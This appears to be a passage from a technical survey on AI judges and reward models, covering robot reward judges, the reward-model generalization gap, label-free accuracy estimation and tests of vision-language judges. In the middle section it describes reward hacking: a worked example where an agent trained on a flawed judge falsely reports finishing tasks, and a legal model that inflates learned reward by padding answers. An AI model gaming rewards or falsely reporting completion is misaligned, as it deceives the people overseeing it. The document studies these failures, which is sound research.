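A judge's usefulness for training can vary just as much. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used judges' scores to weight the demonstrations a robot learned to imitate. The table shows how often the robot then succeeded in 60 trials per task.

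| Task | No judge | Qwen3-VL, zero-shot | Robot-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Put a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Take a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The general model gave the best result on one task but made results worse on two others. Developers can sometimes improve such a judge without further training by rewording its instructions. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used 3 to 10 example attempts to reword the task description, which reduced false passes.

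### Describing the video before judging it

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, had a general model turn the video into text before judging it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. It describes what the robot does, without being told the task.
3. A separate call gets only the description and the task. It states what success would look like and scores the robot's progress.

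Hiding the task from the model in the second step keeps it from biasing the model's description of the video. When GPT-5.3 was asked to score a robot "unfolding" a shirt in a video that showed the robot folding one, the model wrote a program that rewarded any movement.

With GPT-6 Astra, this method beat the robot-trained judges on all three benchmarks. On the ranking test where Robometer scored 0.64, the method scored 0.71 with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon. In a real kitchen setup, a robot usually grabbed a toy ice cream cone instead of the fruit. After about 90 minutes of training on scores from the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, its success rate rose from 10% to 100%.

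The judgment used only text, so the result is encouraging for text-trained judges, but it depends on a good description. Without the list of objects, descriptions often left out what mattered, and the ranking score fell from 0.63 to 0.46. This was below the 0.56 the model scored when it stated the success criterion and judged the video directly. Memmel and colleagues also note that exact distances and positions are hard to put into words.

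Specialised training still helps with some judgments about actions. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to decide which of two generated videos better follows camera commands, such as moving forward or turning. Its agreement with people was 3.4 points higher than GPT-5.5's. The judge compares short segments and takes a majority vote, which suits a series of similar commands. The same approach could fail when judging a shopping agent, because a single unwanted purchase can decide the verdict.

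### Which comparisons isolate text training?

An experiment isolates the effect of text preference training only if the judges being compared differ in nothing else. None of these comparisons does that:

| Comparison | What differs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with captions or screenshots | How the judge sees the final page | Effect of the medium |
| Qwen3-VL before and after robot training | Training on robot scores | Effect of robot data |
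| Robometer with and without comparisons | Training on pairs of attempts | Effect of robot preferences |
| Gemini 3 Flash with and without the D&A method | Judging procedure | Effect of describing first |
| Prometheus-2 and general judges | Base model and training | Which judge is better |
| GPT-5 mini and Robometer | Base model and training | Which judge is better |

A general model may judge trajectories well because its developers also trained it on images, computer use and other agent tasks, so its success doesn't show that preferences learned from text carry over to actions. A direct test could run Flex-Judge and its base model on the same trajectories, once with text records of each page and once with screenshots. The difference between the two models on the text records would measure how much text training helps with the new task. Repeating the comparison with screenshots would show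 whether that gain remains when the pages are shown as images.

### How training on a judge's scores changes the target

A judge can be accurate on existing trajectories but inaccurate on those an agent produces after training on the judge's scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this difference in accuracy the *reward-model generalization gap*. The gap arises because training makes highly scored behaviour more common, including behaviour the judge scores highly by mistake.

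Suppose an agent can either do a task, which is worth 1, or falsely report having done it, which is worth 0. In the recorded data, it makes a false report once in 1,000 attempts. A judge correctly gives real completions a score of 1 but gives false reports a score of 2. Its average error on this data is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, but an agent that maximises the judge's score will make a false report every time.

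Developers usually penalise an agent for moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal agent multiplies each action's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) refers to this as exponential tilting. In the example, it gives:

| Training | Share of false reports | Judge's average score | True average value |
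|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| β = 0.2 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| β = 0.1 | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the judge's scores rise while the agent gets worse. Retesting the judge on the old data would still show an error of 0.002.

Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that this is a general problem. On a fixed data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees good behaviour after optimisation. But for any average error above zero, there are distributions on which a judge with that error can still produce a badly behaved agent. In the example, the judge stops preferring the real completion only if its two scores are wrong by at least 1 point in total. If all of that error falls on the rare false report, it adds only 0.001 to the average error, so any average error below 0.001 would be safe. If false reports were ten times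 rarer, the safe limit would be ten times lower. A developer who doesn't know how rare the harmful behaviour is can't tell how accurate the judge needs to be.

This also happens in text. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose learned reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. Its answers grew longer until most reached the length limit. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, studies a related failure, in which a reward model that worked for the agent trained alongside it fails when developers reuse it to train a new agent.

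Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave a robot in training top scores for picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward's scores, compared with 85% with Robometer's.

Accuracy on a fixed test is still a useful guide. Across three simulated tasks in *RoboReward*, it correlated at 0.83 with the robot's success after training. The same pattern appeared on a real robot learning to move a toy monkey. Success rose from 5% to 75% with human scores, 50% with the model RoboReward 8B and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was less accurate than RoboReward 8B on the benchmark. Fluri and colleagues' result shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does.

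Developers can reduce the risk by labelling new trajectories as the agent changes. The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues needs no new labels, but in the example with β = 0.1, each recorded false report would need a weight of about 957. A set of 1,000 labelled attempts would include only about one false report, so the correction would depend almost entirely on that label.

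## Can accuracy in a new medium be estimated without labels?

Developers can't determine how accurate a judge is in a new medium from unlabelled data alone, so every estimation method relies on an assumption about how the judge's errors relate to something they can measure. For image classifiers, the best estimates are often within a few percentage points of the truth, though they can be off by 10 to 20 points when the new data contains unfamiliar kinds of items. Researchers have studied some of the same signals in text reward models, but none of the experiments below estimates a judge's accuracy after a move from text to another medium.

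### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a text-trained judge picks the better photograph in each of 1,000 pairs. In one world, people agree with it on 900 pairs. In another, all of those people's preferences are reversed, so they agree with it on only 100. The photographs, the judge's scores and the labelled text are the same in both worlds, so any method that uses only these gives the same estimate in both. An estimate of 90% would be 80 points too high in the second world. The most cautious estimate, 50%, is 40 points off in both.

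The impossibility theorems described earlier concern training a judge, while this argument concerns measuring the accuracy of an existing one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Without restrictions on the classifier, its target accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the data, fix the probability of each label for every target input. In general, estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Collecting more images doesn't help because, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* points out, more unlabelled inputs show more precisely how the inputs are distributed but not which labels go with them.

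People rarely reverse all their preferences, but ordinary shifts cause the same problem. In an example adapted from Garg and colleagues, a judge passes polished outputs and fails rough ones. On text, half the outputs are good, and 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones are polished, so the judge's error is 20%. In the new medium, only 36% of outputs are polished. There are two standard ways to explain the drop:

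- Under label shift, good and bad outputs are polished as often as before, so only 10% of the outputs can be good. The error is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 28%.
- Under covariate shift, a polished output is still good 75% of the time and a rough one 12.5% of the time. The error is 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 17%.

The reweighting methods described earlier can calculate either figure, but the data can't show which one is right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimators commonly assume covariate shift, an assumption that rules out any change in people's preferences. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that developers also generally can't estimate the joint error λ without target labels.

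### Detecting a shift is easier than detecting harm

A more modest goal is to detect that the data has changed. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several *two-sample tests* in *Failing Loudly* (2018). These tests check whether two sets of items could plausibly come from the same distribution. The best test overall compared the probabilities an image classifier gave each label on the source and target images. It detected 47% of simulated shifts with 100 target images and 79% with 10,000. Training a separate classifier to tell source from target detected 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes.

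Some of the shifts the tests detected did no harm. In one experiment, a classifier learned to recognise objects photographed from one half of a full circle of angles, then classified photos of them from the other half. The tests detected the change, but accuracy didn't fall. They even detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of the MNIST digits, where the sixes slant slightly differently.

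Between text and images, a test on raw inputs will always detect a shift, and so will a test on most shared representations, because the embedding gap separates the media. This happens whether the judge is good or bad. A test on the judge's verdicts won't detect a shift even if every verdict is wrong, because random ordering keeps the verdicts split about evenly in any medium. The size of the score differences can change, but this doesn't show whether accuracy has risen or fallen.

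To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues obtained labels for the items that most clearly belonged to the target and checked the classifier's accuracy on them. This still required labels, though far fewer than labelling the whole sample would have.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tried to separate harmful from harmless shifts without target labels. Their method, CALD, monitors models that classify rows of a table:

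1. Take a small labelled set of familiar data and an unlabelled batch of new data.
2. Briefly retrain the model's last layers to be right on the labelled set while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch.
3. Measure the loss on the labelled set. If the new batch is familiar, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the batch is very different, they interfere less and the loss falls.
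4. Raise an alarm if the loss is lower than in about 95% of trial runs with familiar batches.

They tested it on 14 datasets, seven of which had a harmful shift, meaning that accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points. The table shows their published results, averaged separately over the seven datasets with a harmful shift and the seven without.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | No alarm on harmless shifts |
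|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test (MMD) | 94% | 17% |
| Model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
| CALD, with the model TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD, with the model TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The two-sample test caught most harmful shifts mainly because it flagged nearly everything. CALD did better, but its best version beat a simple confidence measure by only 12 points on harmless shifts. The researchers chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data they knew was shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar results on average.

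Some of the 14 datasets consisted of image or text embeddings, but none moved from one medium to the other. In a simulation where the inputs were displaced harmlessly, CALD mostly raised no alarm at 0.7 standard deviations but did at 2.1 and 7.1. The embedding gap is also a displacement, usually a large one, so CALD would probably raise an alarm whenever a judge moved from text to images, even if the offset cancelled in every comparison. Nguyen and colleagues show that no monitor based only on input features can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, because harm depends on how many items move into the region where the model makes mistakes. Their method doesn't cover concept shift.

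### Counting the uncertain verdicts

Garg and colleagues' own estimator, *average thresholded confidence*, predicts an error rate from how often the model is unsure. For a reward model, a natural measure of confidence is the margin, the absolute difference between the two scores. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a larger margin into a higher probability for the judge's choice, so thresholding either one gives the same result. The method works as follows:

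1. Run the judge on 1,000 labelled text pairs. Suppose it gets 100 wrong, an error of 10%.
2. Find the margin that exactly 10% of the text pairs fall below, say 0.5.
3. Run the judge on 1,000 unlabelled image pairs and count the margins below 0.5. If there are 280, the predicted error is 28%.

The method requires only that, in both media, the number of pairs below the threshold match the number the judge gets wrong, even if they aren't the same pairs.

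Predicted and actual error can match even when a judge relies partly on a shortcut. Suppose the better answer gets 1.0 point for its substance and the longer answer gets 1.2 points for its length. The better answer wins by 2.2 points when it is longer and loses by 0.2 when it is shorter. If the two cues conflict on 10% of text pairs and 28% of image pairs, the predicted error on images is 28%, which is correct. Garg and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple model with one reliable and one unreliable cue.

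If the encoder drops most of the visual detail, though, substance might be worth only 0.1 points on images. The better answer then wins by 1.3 points when it is longer and loses by 1.1 when it is shorter. No margin is below 0.5, so the predicted error is 0%, but the judge is wrong on 28% of pairs. Garg and colleagues describe the same failure in their model, where a narrower range for the reliable cue makes the method overestimate accuracy. The estimate can also be wrong when only the scale changes. If every margin is halved on images, the predicted error rises even though no verdict changes.

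The table gives the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy in some of their experiments. "Average confidence" estimates accuracy as the model's mean probability for its chosen label. Both methods used probabilities calibrated on the source.

| Shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected again | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
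| Online comments (text) | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classifier had to recognise familiar categories from subtypes it had never seen, and the estimates were much worse. That isn't encouraging for a judge trained without any preference labels for images.

### How reliable is a judge's confidence?

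*CAMEL* (2026) adapts the margin to judges that write their verdict, using the difference between the log-probabilities of the words "A" and "B". On the judge's text training data, accuracy rose sharply with this margin. But large margins don't guarantee accuracy on other data. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), reward models trained on two safety-related collections, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, learned fairly large margins but were less accurate on a different set of text pairs than a model trained on Reddit posts. Another reward model supplied the labels for that test, so it measures agreement with that model, not with people.

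LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on distribution shift in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They measured a small reward model's accuracy and confidence on pairs of English summaries and on the same material translated into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the two measures.

| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
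|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted words in the summaries at random. With a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, the text became nonsense and confidence fell to match accuracy. Translation had an effect similar to that of a few changes, and they suggest that the model's multilingual training made foreign text look fairly familiar to it. A shared encoder might do the same for images. A text-trained judge would then be overconfident about pictures that seem familiar, and thresholded confidence would underestimate its error.

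LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect the translated pairs with an energy score, −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), which falls as the judge's scores rise and should be higher for unfamiliar pairs. Given one original pair and one with translated summaries, it identified the translated one 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the energy score depends on the level of the judge's scores as well as the difference between them. If images lower both scores by 10, the energy score rises by 10 while the verdict stays the same, so it can flag a harmless change. If images raise both scores, the pairs look more familiar than they are, and it can miss a harmful shift.

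More recent vision-language models aren't much better at detecting their own mistakes. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence measures in 12 such models by how often a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. Measures based on the probabilities of the words in the answer mostly averaged 55% to 58%. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "true", averaged 71%. The models were answering questions rather than giving preference verdicts. A developer would also want to know how many of a judge's confident verdicts are wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes this in its score for reward models, but calculating it requires labels.

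### Disagreement between training runs

Another approach is to train the same model twice and count how often the two versions disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate was close to each version's error rate on several sets of small images. Even when the two runs used the same training data and differed only in random choices such as the order of the data, the true error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

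They proved that the error rate and the disagreement rate are equal on average if the collection of possible runs is calibrated. For a pairwise judge, this means that if 90% of runs choose the first output on a group of pairs, the first output is the right choice for 90% of those pairs. A randomly chosen run then errs on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them, and two randomly chosen runs also disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. If the first output is right for only 60% of the pairs, the error rises to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%, but the runs still disagree on only 18%.

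Jiang and colleagues trained models on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the others. With pre-trained models, disagreement roughly matched error except when moving from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. All of these tests were between kinds of picture, so a move from text to pictures could easily be another exception. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels.

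Developers usually make a language-model judge by lightly fine-tuning a large existing model, and two judges made this way may share most of their mistakes. In Garg and colleagues' tests with a fine-tuned language model, estimates from disagreement were off by 17.9 points on the Amazon reviews and 16.7 on the online comments, much larger errors than either confidence method produced.

### Agreement that follows the same line as accuracy

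Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement even when it doesn't equal accuracy. On many image benchmarks, plotting models' source accuracy against their target accuracy gives nearly a straight line, once a standard transformation (the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, Φ⁻¹) has stretched both scales. When this happens, the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks fall on almost the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the line to agreement rates and then use it to predict accuracy:

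Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Suppose the agreement rates of several judges on text and images give a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. For a judge that is 90% accurate on text, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the right-hand side is 0.73 and the predicted accuracy on images is about 77%.

Unlike other estimators, the method includes a check. If the agreement rates don't form a line, the accuracies probably don't either, so the developer knows to distrust the estimate. Where the line held, Baek and colleagues' estimates were within about 2 points of the true accuracy on average. It didn't hold for tissue images from different hospitals or for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. The check can't catch every failure, though. If all the judges learned the same misleading preference from text, their agreement rates could form a perfect line even when their judgments were wrong.

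*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to fine-tuned models, including CLIP and several language models. Runs that differed only in the order or selection of training data agreed too much on new data. Starting each run with a different random final layer solved this. On distorted images, the relative error of the estimates was about 15% with random final layers and 37% with different data orders. Developers could do the same for a reward model, which usually gets a new final layer to produce the score. A judge that writes out its verdicts usually keeps its existing output layer, so developers would need another source of variety, such as different base models. The experiments covered images and text separately and didn't test transfer between them.

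### A critic that disagrees as much as possible

An estimate that is right on average can still be far too optimistic in a particular case. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore calculate an upper limit. They train a second model, the *critic*, to agree with the judge on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. As before, D_S and D_T are the shares of source and target items on which two judges disagree. With h for the judge and c for the critic, the limit is:

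e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + D_T(h, c) − D_S(h, c) + sampling term

If c matched people's verdicts, D_S and D_T would be the judge's error rates, and the two sides would be equal apart from the sampling term. So the limit holds whenever the judge's disagreement with the critic grows at least as much as its disagreement with people does from text to the new medium. Suppose the judge errs on 10% of text pairs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of text pairs and 34% of image pairs. The limit is then 10 + 34 − 4 = 40%, plus a sampling term of 4.8 points for 5,000 pairs from each medium at 99% confidence.

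This limit is much tighter than the one based on the HΔH-divergence because it has to hold only for the judge in question. The table shows results from 11 image datasets and excludes models trained to make the domains look alike. The last column gives the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | Average gap between estimated and true error | True error within estimate |
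|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic using all the model's features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic using only the model's outputs | 15.0 points | 99% |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate of these methods, but it overestimated accuracy 70% of the time, and Rosenfeld and Garg found that these overestimates grew as the true error rose. The critic gave looser estimates but overestimated accuracy much less often. It was less reliable when training had made the domains look alike, because that also hides the differences a critic could use. In that situation, the limit based on outputs held in only 75% of cases.

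Changing the medium creates a problem that these image datasets don't test. If a linear critic receives the vectors of both outputs, it can use the embedding gap to recognise image pairs and choose the first output in every one, while still mostly agreeing with the judge on text. It then disagrees with the judge on about half the image pairs, so the limit for a judge with 10% text error is about 60%, which is useless for pairwise verdicts. A critic that receives only the difference between the two vectors can't do this, because a constant gap cancels. But it may be unable to represent people's real preferences, in which case the limit could be too low.

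### Recent estimators and where researchers have tested them

The newest general-purpose estimators have brought small gains. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, which blends CLIP's predictions with those of the classifier under test, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how closely the classifier matches the blend. Across 18 sets of results, its estimates were off by 6.53 points on average, compared with 6.72 for the best earlier method. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP raised the average error to 7.32, a larger change than FRAP's gain over the earlier method.

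Other recent estimators rely on the structure of a particular field. For tabular data, the reweighting method of Amoukou and colleagues gave estimates 30% to 70% more accurate than those of earlier methods. An estimator in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) used the label shares in the training data as a reference and was mostly within 10 points of the true error rate. The correction by Lee and colleagues for language models that grade answers needs labelled examples from the new medium if the models' error rates change there.

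| Method | What has to be true | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | The share of low-confidence items equals the error rate in both domains | Image and text classifiers |
| Disagreement between runs | The runs are calibrated on the target | Image and text classifiers |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Accuracy and agreement follow the same line | Image classifiers and fine-tuned language models |
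| Critic | Disagreement with the critic grows at least as much as disagreement with people | Image classifiers |
| FRAP | The blended predictions are a good substitute for labels | Image classifiers |
| CALD (alarm only) | Harmful shifts make self-contradiction easier | Models for tables, some using image or text embeddings |
| Energy score (alarm only) | The judge gives unfamiliar pairs lower scores | A text reward model |

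Only the last row involves a preference judge, and none involves a change of modality. Researchers could test the estimators on text-trained judges without collecting new labels by hiding the human labels of an existing image benchmark until the estimates are ready. The result would depend on the benchmark. Many pairs in VL-RewardBench were chosen to be hard for small models, so a judge built on a similar model is likely to make unusually many confident mistakes on it. Thresholded confidence would then look worse than on ordinary image pairs.

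## Which tests reveal a failing judge without labels?

Developers can catch some failures by changing a judge's input, for example by hiding the image, planting an error or reversing the order of the outputs. These tests can expose a judge that ignores the image or favours one position, but a judge can pass them all and still prefer the wrong outputs. A judge that does use the image can also fail a test of whether it does. Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because models share many of their mistakes. Developers can measure accuracy directly with a few hundred human labels from the new medium.

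### What a flip rate says about error

Matched items give a lower limit on a judge's error in the new medium, as well as the upper limit from the earlier inequality. Let f be the judge's flip rate, e_S its error on the text versions, e_T its error on the images, and δ the share of items whose correct verdict changes with the medium.

The upper limit on e_T is f + e_S + δ. If the verdict flipped, either the judge was wrong about the text or the image, or the right verdict changed. So f ≤ e_S + e_T + δ, which gives a lower limit on e_T of f − e_S − δ.

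Together these give:

f − (e_S + δ) ≤ e_T ≤ f + (e_S + δ)

With a flip rate of 0.25, a text error of 0.10 and a δ of 0.05, the image error lies between 0.10 and 0.40. In the best case, 10 percentage points of the flips correct mistakes the judge made on text, 5 points follow changes in the right verdict, and 10 points are new errors. In the worst case, the judge repeats all its text mistakes on images, every flip is a new error, and the judge misses every change in the right verdict.

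The width of the bracket depends only on e_S and δ. If the flip rate were 0.05, the image error would lie between 0 and 0.20. A high flip rate can therefore show that a judge makes many errors, and a low one puts an upper limit on how many it makes. The argument also works with more than two answers, so it applies to exam questions like those van Sprang and colleagues used.

The developer has to know the judge's text error on these items, since an average from another benchmark may not apply. The captions also have to include whatever decides the verdict. If 8% leave it out, the right verdict for those items may differ between caption and picture, which could raise δ from 0.05 to 0.13 and widen the bracket to 0.02–0.48. Finally, the matched items have to represent the images the judge will evaluate. Captions rarely mention subtle visual defects, so the bracket may apply only to defects that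 are easy to describe.

### Hiding the image

In the blanked-image test, a developer runs the judge once with the image and once with a blank in its place. The share of verdicts that change limits how much the image can improve the judge's accuracy. If only 8% change, accuracy can be at most 8 points higher with the image than without it. A large share doesn't show that the image helps, because a judge could change half its verdicts and be no more accurate.

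With labelled data, researchers can measure how much the image contributes to accuracy. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured this for six models in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Seeing the image raised accuracy by at most 2.9 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 4.0 points on VL-RewardBench. Hiding the image lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' reward models by a similar 2.8 points on familiar data.

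Zou and colleagues trace the problem to a preference for informative answers. They asked GPT-4o to pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 59 points lower when people preferred the less informative answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 41 points lower. Making the answers equally long reduced these gaps to 45 and 34 points, so length explains only part of them. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, which the photograph didn't show. The model answered that the name wasn't visible when asked directly, but as a judge it chose the answer with an invented name.

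A small gain from the image doesn't always mean the judge is failing, since text-only shortcuts can reveal the better answer in most pairs. The test is more informative on pairs where the wording doesn't reveal it.

A judge may also react to a blank image for reasons unrelated to what the original image showed. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* reports that four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was a picture from a different question. Four open models showed the opposite pattern, changing 24% with a blank and 41% with a wrong picture. Using both tests helps separate a judge's response to a missing image from its response to the image's content.

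The blanked-image test reveals much less when the outputs are images, because blanking them leaves a judge nothing to compare. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked judges which of several computer vision methods had produced the best result on a named criterion, such as sharpness, and took the correct answers from claims in the original research papers. With the images blanked, the six judges' accuracy fell to about the 32% expected from guessing. But they kept 86% to 97% of their original accuracy when "Which output is better overall?" replaced the criterion. Their verdicts evidently depended on the images but only a little on the criterion. Some of that accuracy may be legitimate, because the sharpest output may often be the best overall. Developers could run a stricter version of this second test without labels by asking about two criteria that should favour different outputs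 and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Planting an error

In a planted-error test, the developer takes a good output, adds a known mistake and checks whether the judge prefers the original. The developer already knows the right verdict, so the test needs no human labels. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes more than 4,000 such cases covering 40 kinds of error, including invented objects, wrong positions and visual defects. The four models it tested often missed the errors, in some cases more than half of them.

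The detection rate is the judge's accuracy on artificial pairs, which may be easier or harder than real ones. Like the altered video clips described earlier, planted errors can't test matters of taste. They also mustn't be recognisable from the text alone. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, one set of questions showed a map with one US state highlighted and asked for its capital. At first, judges detected nearly all the errors without seeing the map because the written solutions named the state. Even with the name removed, judges could still spot the false capital because it was usually not among the multiple-choice options. Fixing both problems reduced the set from 48 questions to 22.

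### Why a judge can fail a test and still use the image

The same paper compares two ways of testing whether a judge uses an image. Suppose a chart's tallest bar is red, but a written solution says it is blue.

- The *grounded-error detection rate* (GEDR) leaves the chart alone. The judge scores a correct solution and the faulty one, and the GEDR is the share of cases in which the correct one scores higher.
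- The *Verdict Grounding Score* (VGS) keeps the faulty solution and edits the chart so that the tallest bar really is blue. Since the solution is now correct, the verdict should change. The VGS is the share of verdicts that change, minus the share that change when the researchers merely re-encode the original image.

A judge that ignores the image has a VGS of 0. A perfect judge has a VGS of 1, but so does a judge that is always wrong, since its verdicts also change every time.

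The paper's first theorem shows that a low VGS doesn't prove that a judge ignores the image. A verdict can change only if the judge's reading of the relevant detail changes, so the VGS can't exceed the share of edits that alter this reading. A judge that reads ordinary charts well can still have a low VGS, because it may miss the recoloured bar, or detect it but follow the text instead.

The second theorem measures how much the edits are to blame. Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the detail correctly, π₂ the same share for edited images, and n the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Under the paper's assumptions, the GEDR equals π₁ and the VGS equals π₂ − n, so:

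π₁ − π₂ = GEDR − VGS − n

Suppose the GEDR is 0.80, 45% of verdicts change after the edit, and 5% change after re-encoding. The VGS is then 0.40, and the judge reads the detail correctly 35 percentage points less often in the edited images.

Two more results follow:

- The VGS can't exceed the GEDR unless the edit makes the detail easier to read. The VGS can therefore understate how well a judge reads ordinary images, but it normally can't overstate it.
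- If the text gives no clue to which solution is correct, a judge that ignores the image prefers the correct one at most half the time. A true GEDR above 0.5 therefore shows that the judge uses the image, whatever its VGS.

The researchers tested nine judges on four datasets, giving 36 combinations, or cells. ChartQA supplied 100 items, HallusionBench 104, MathVista 16 and ScienceQA 22. The maps came from ScienceQA. The table gives each judge's average over the four datasets.

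| Judge | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 |

The GEDR was at least as high as the VGS in 35 of the 36 cells, and higher in all 18 cells from the two larger datasets. The one exception was a small difference on MathVista's 16 items. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge acted on only about 54% of the edits whose detail it could otherwise read. Because the researchers had worked out the theory after seeing this pattern, they then predicted the same pattern for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and it held on all four datasets.

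In six cells, rejecting every judge with a VGS below 0.20 would have raised a false alarm, because the GEDR was above 0.5. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision on the maps. It detected every planted error (a GEDR of 1.00) but had a VGS of 0.00. The main cause was probably the pass mark that turned its scores into verdicts. After the edit, its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed the mark. The GEDR compares two scores directly, so it picked up differences that the pass mark hid.

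The theorems assume that the verdict depends on a single visual detail and that a judge that misreads this detail in the original never mistakes it for the planted value. The second assumption fails on two of the datasets, where the detail has only two possible values. Even so, developers who report a VGS can easily report the GEDR too, because it requires no edited images.

A high score on either measure does not mean that a judge chooses well. When asked to pick the best of several solutions to ChartQA questions, VisualPRM-8B chose one with a visual error 42% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 11% of the time, although Claude scored much lower on both measures.

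### Reversing the order and looking for cycles

A judge should pick the same output whichever one comes first. If each pair has one right answer, a judge whose choice changes with the order is wrong in exactly one of the two orders. A judge that changes its choice on 30% of pairs therefore has an average error of at least 15% over both orders. Calculating this minimum requires no labels.

Current image judges often fail this test. On questions with two to four options, Vu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same image in every order 65% of the time and Gemma-4-E4B 20% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Gemma showed no clear preference for the last position, so counting how often it chose each position would not have revealed the problem. *Order Matters* (2026), however, reports a bias of up to 15% towards the first option when models judge sequences of images.

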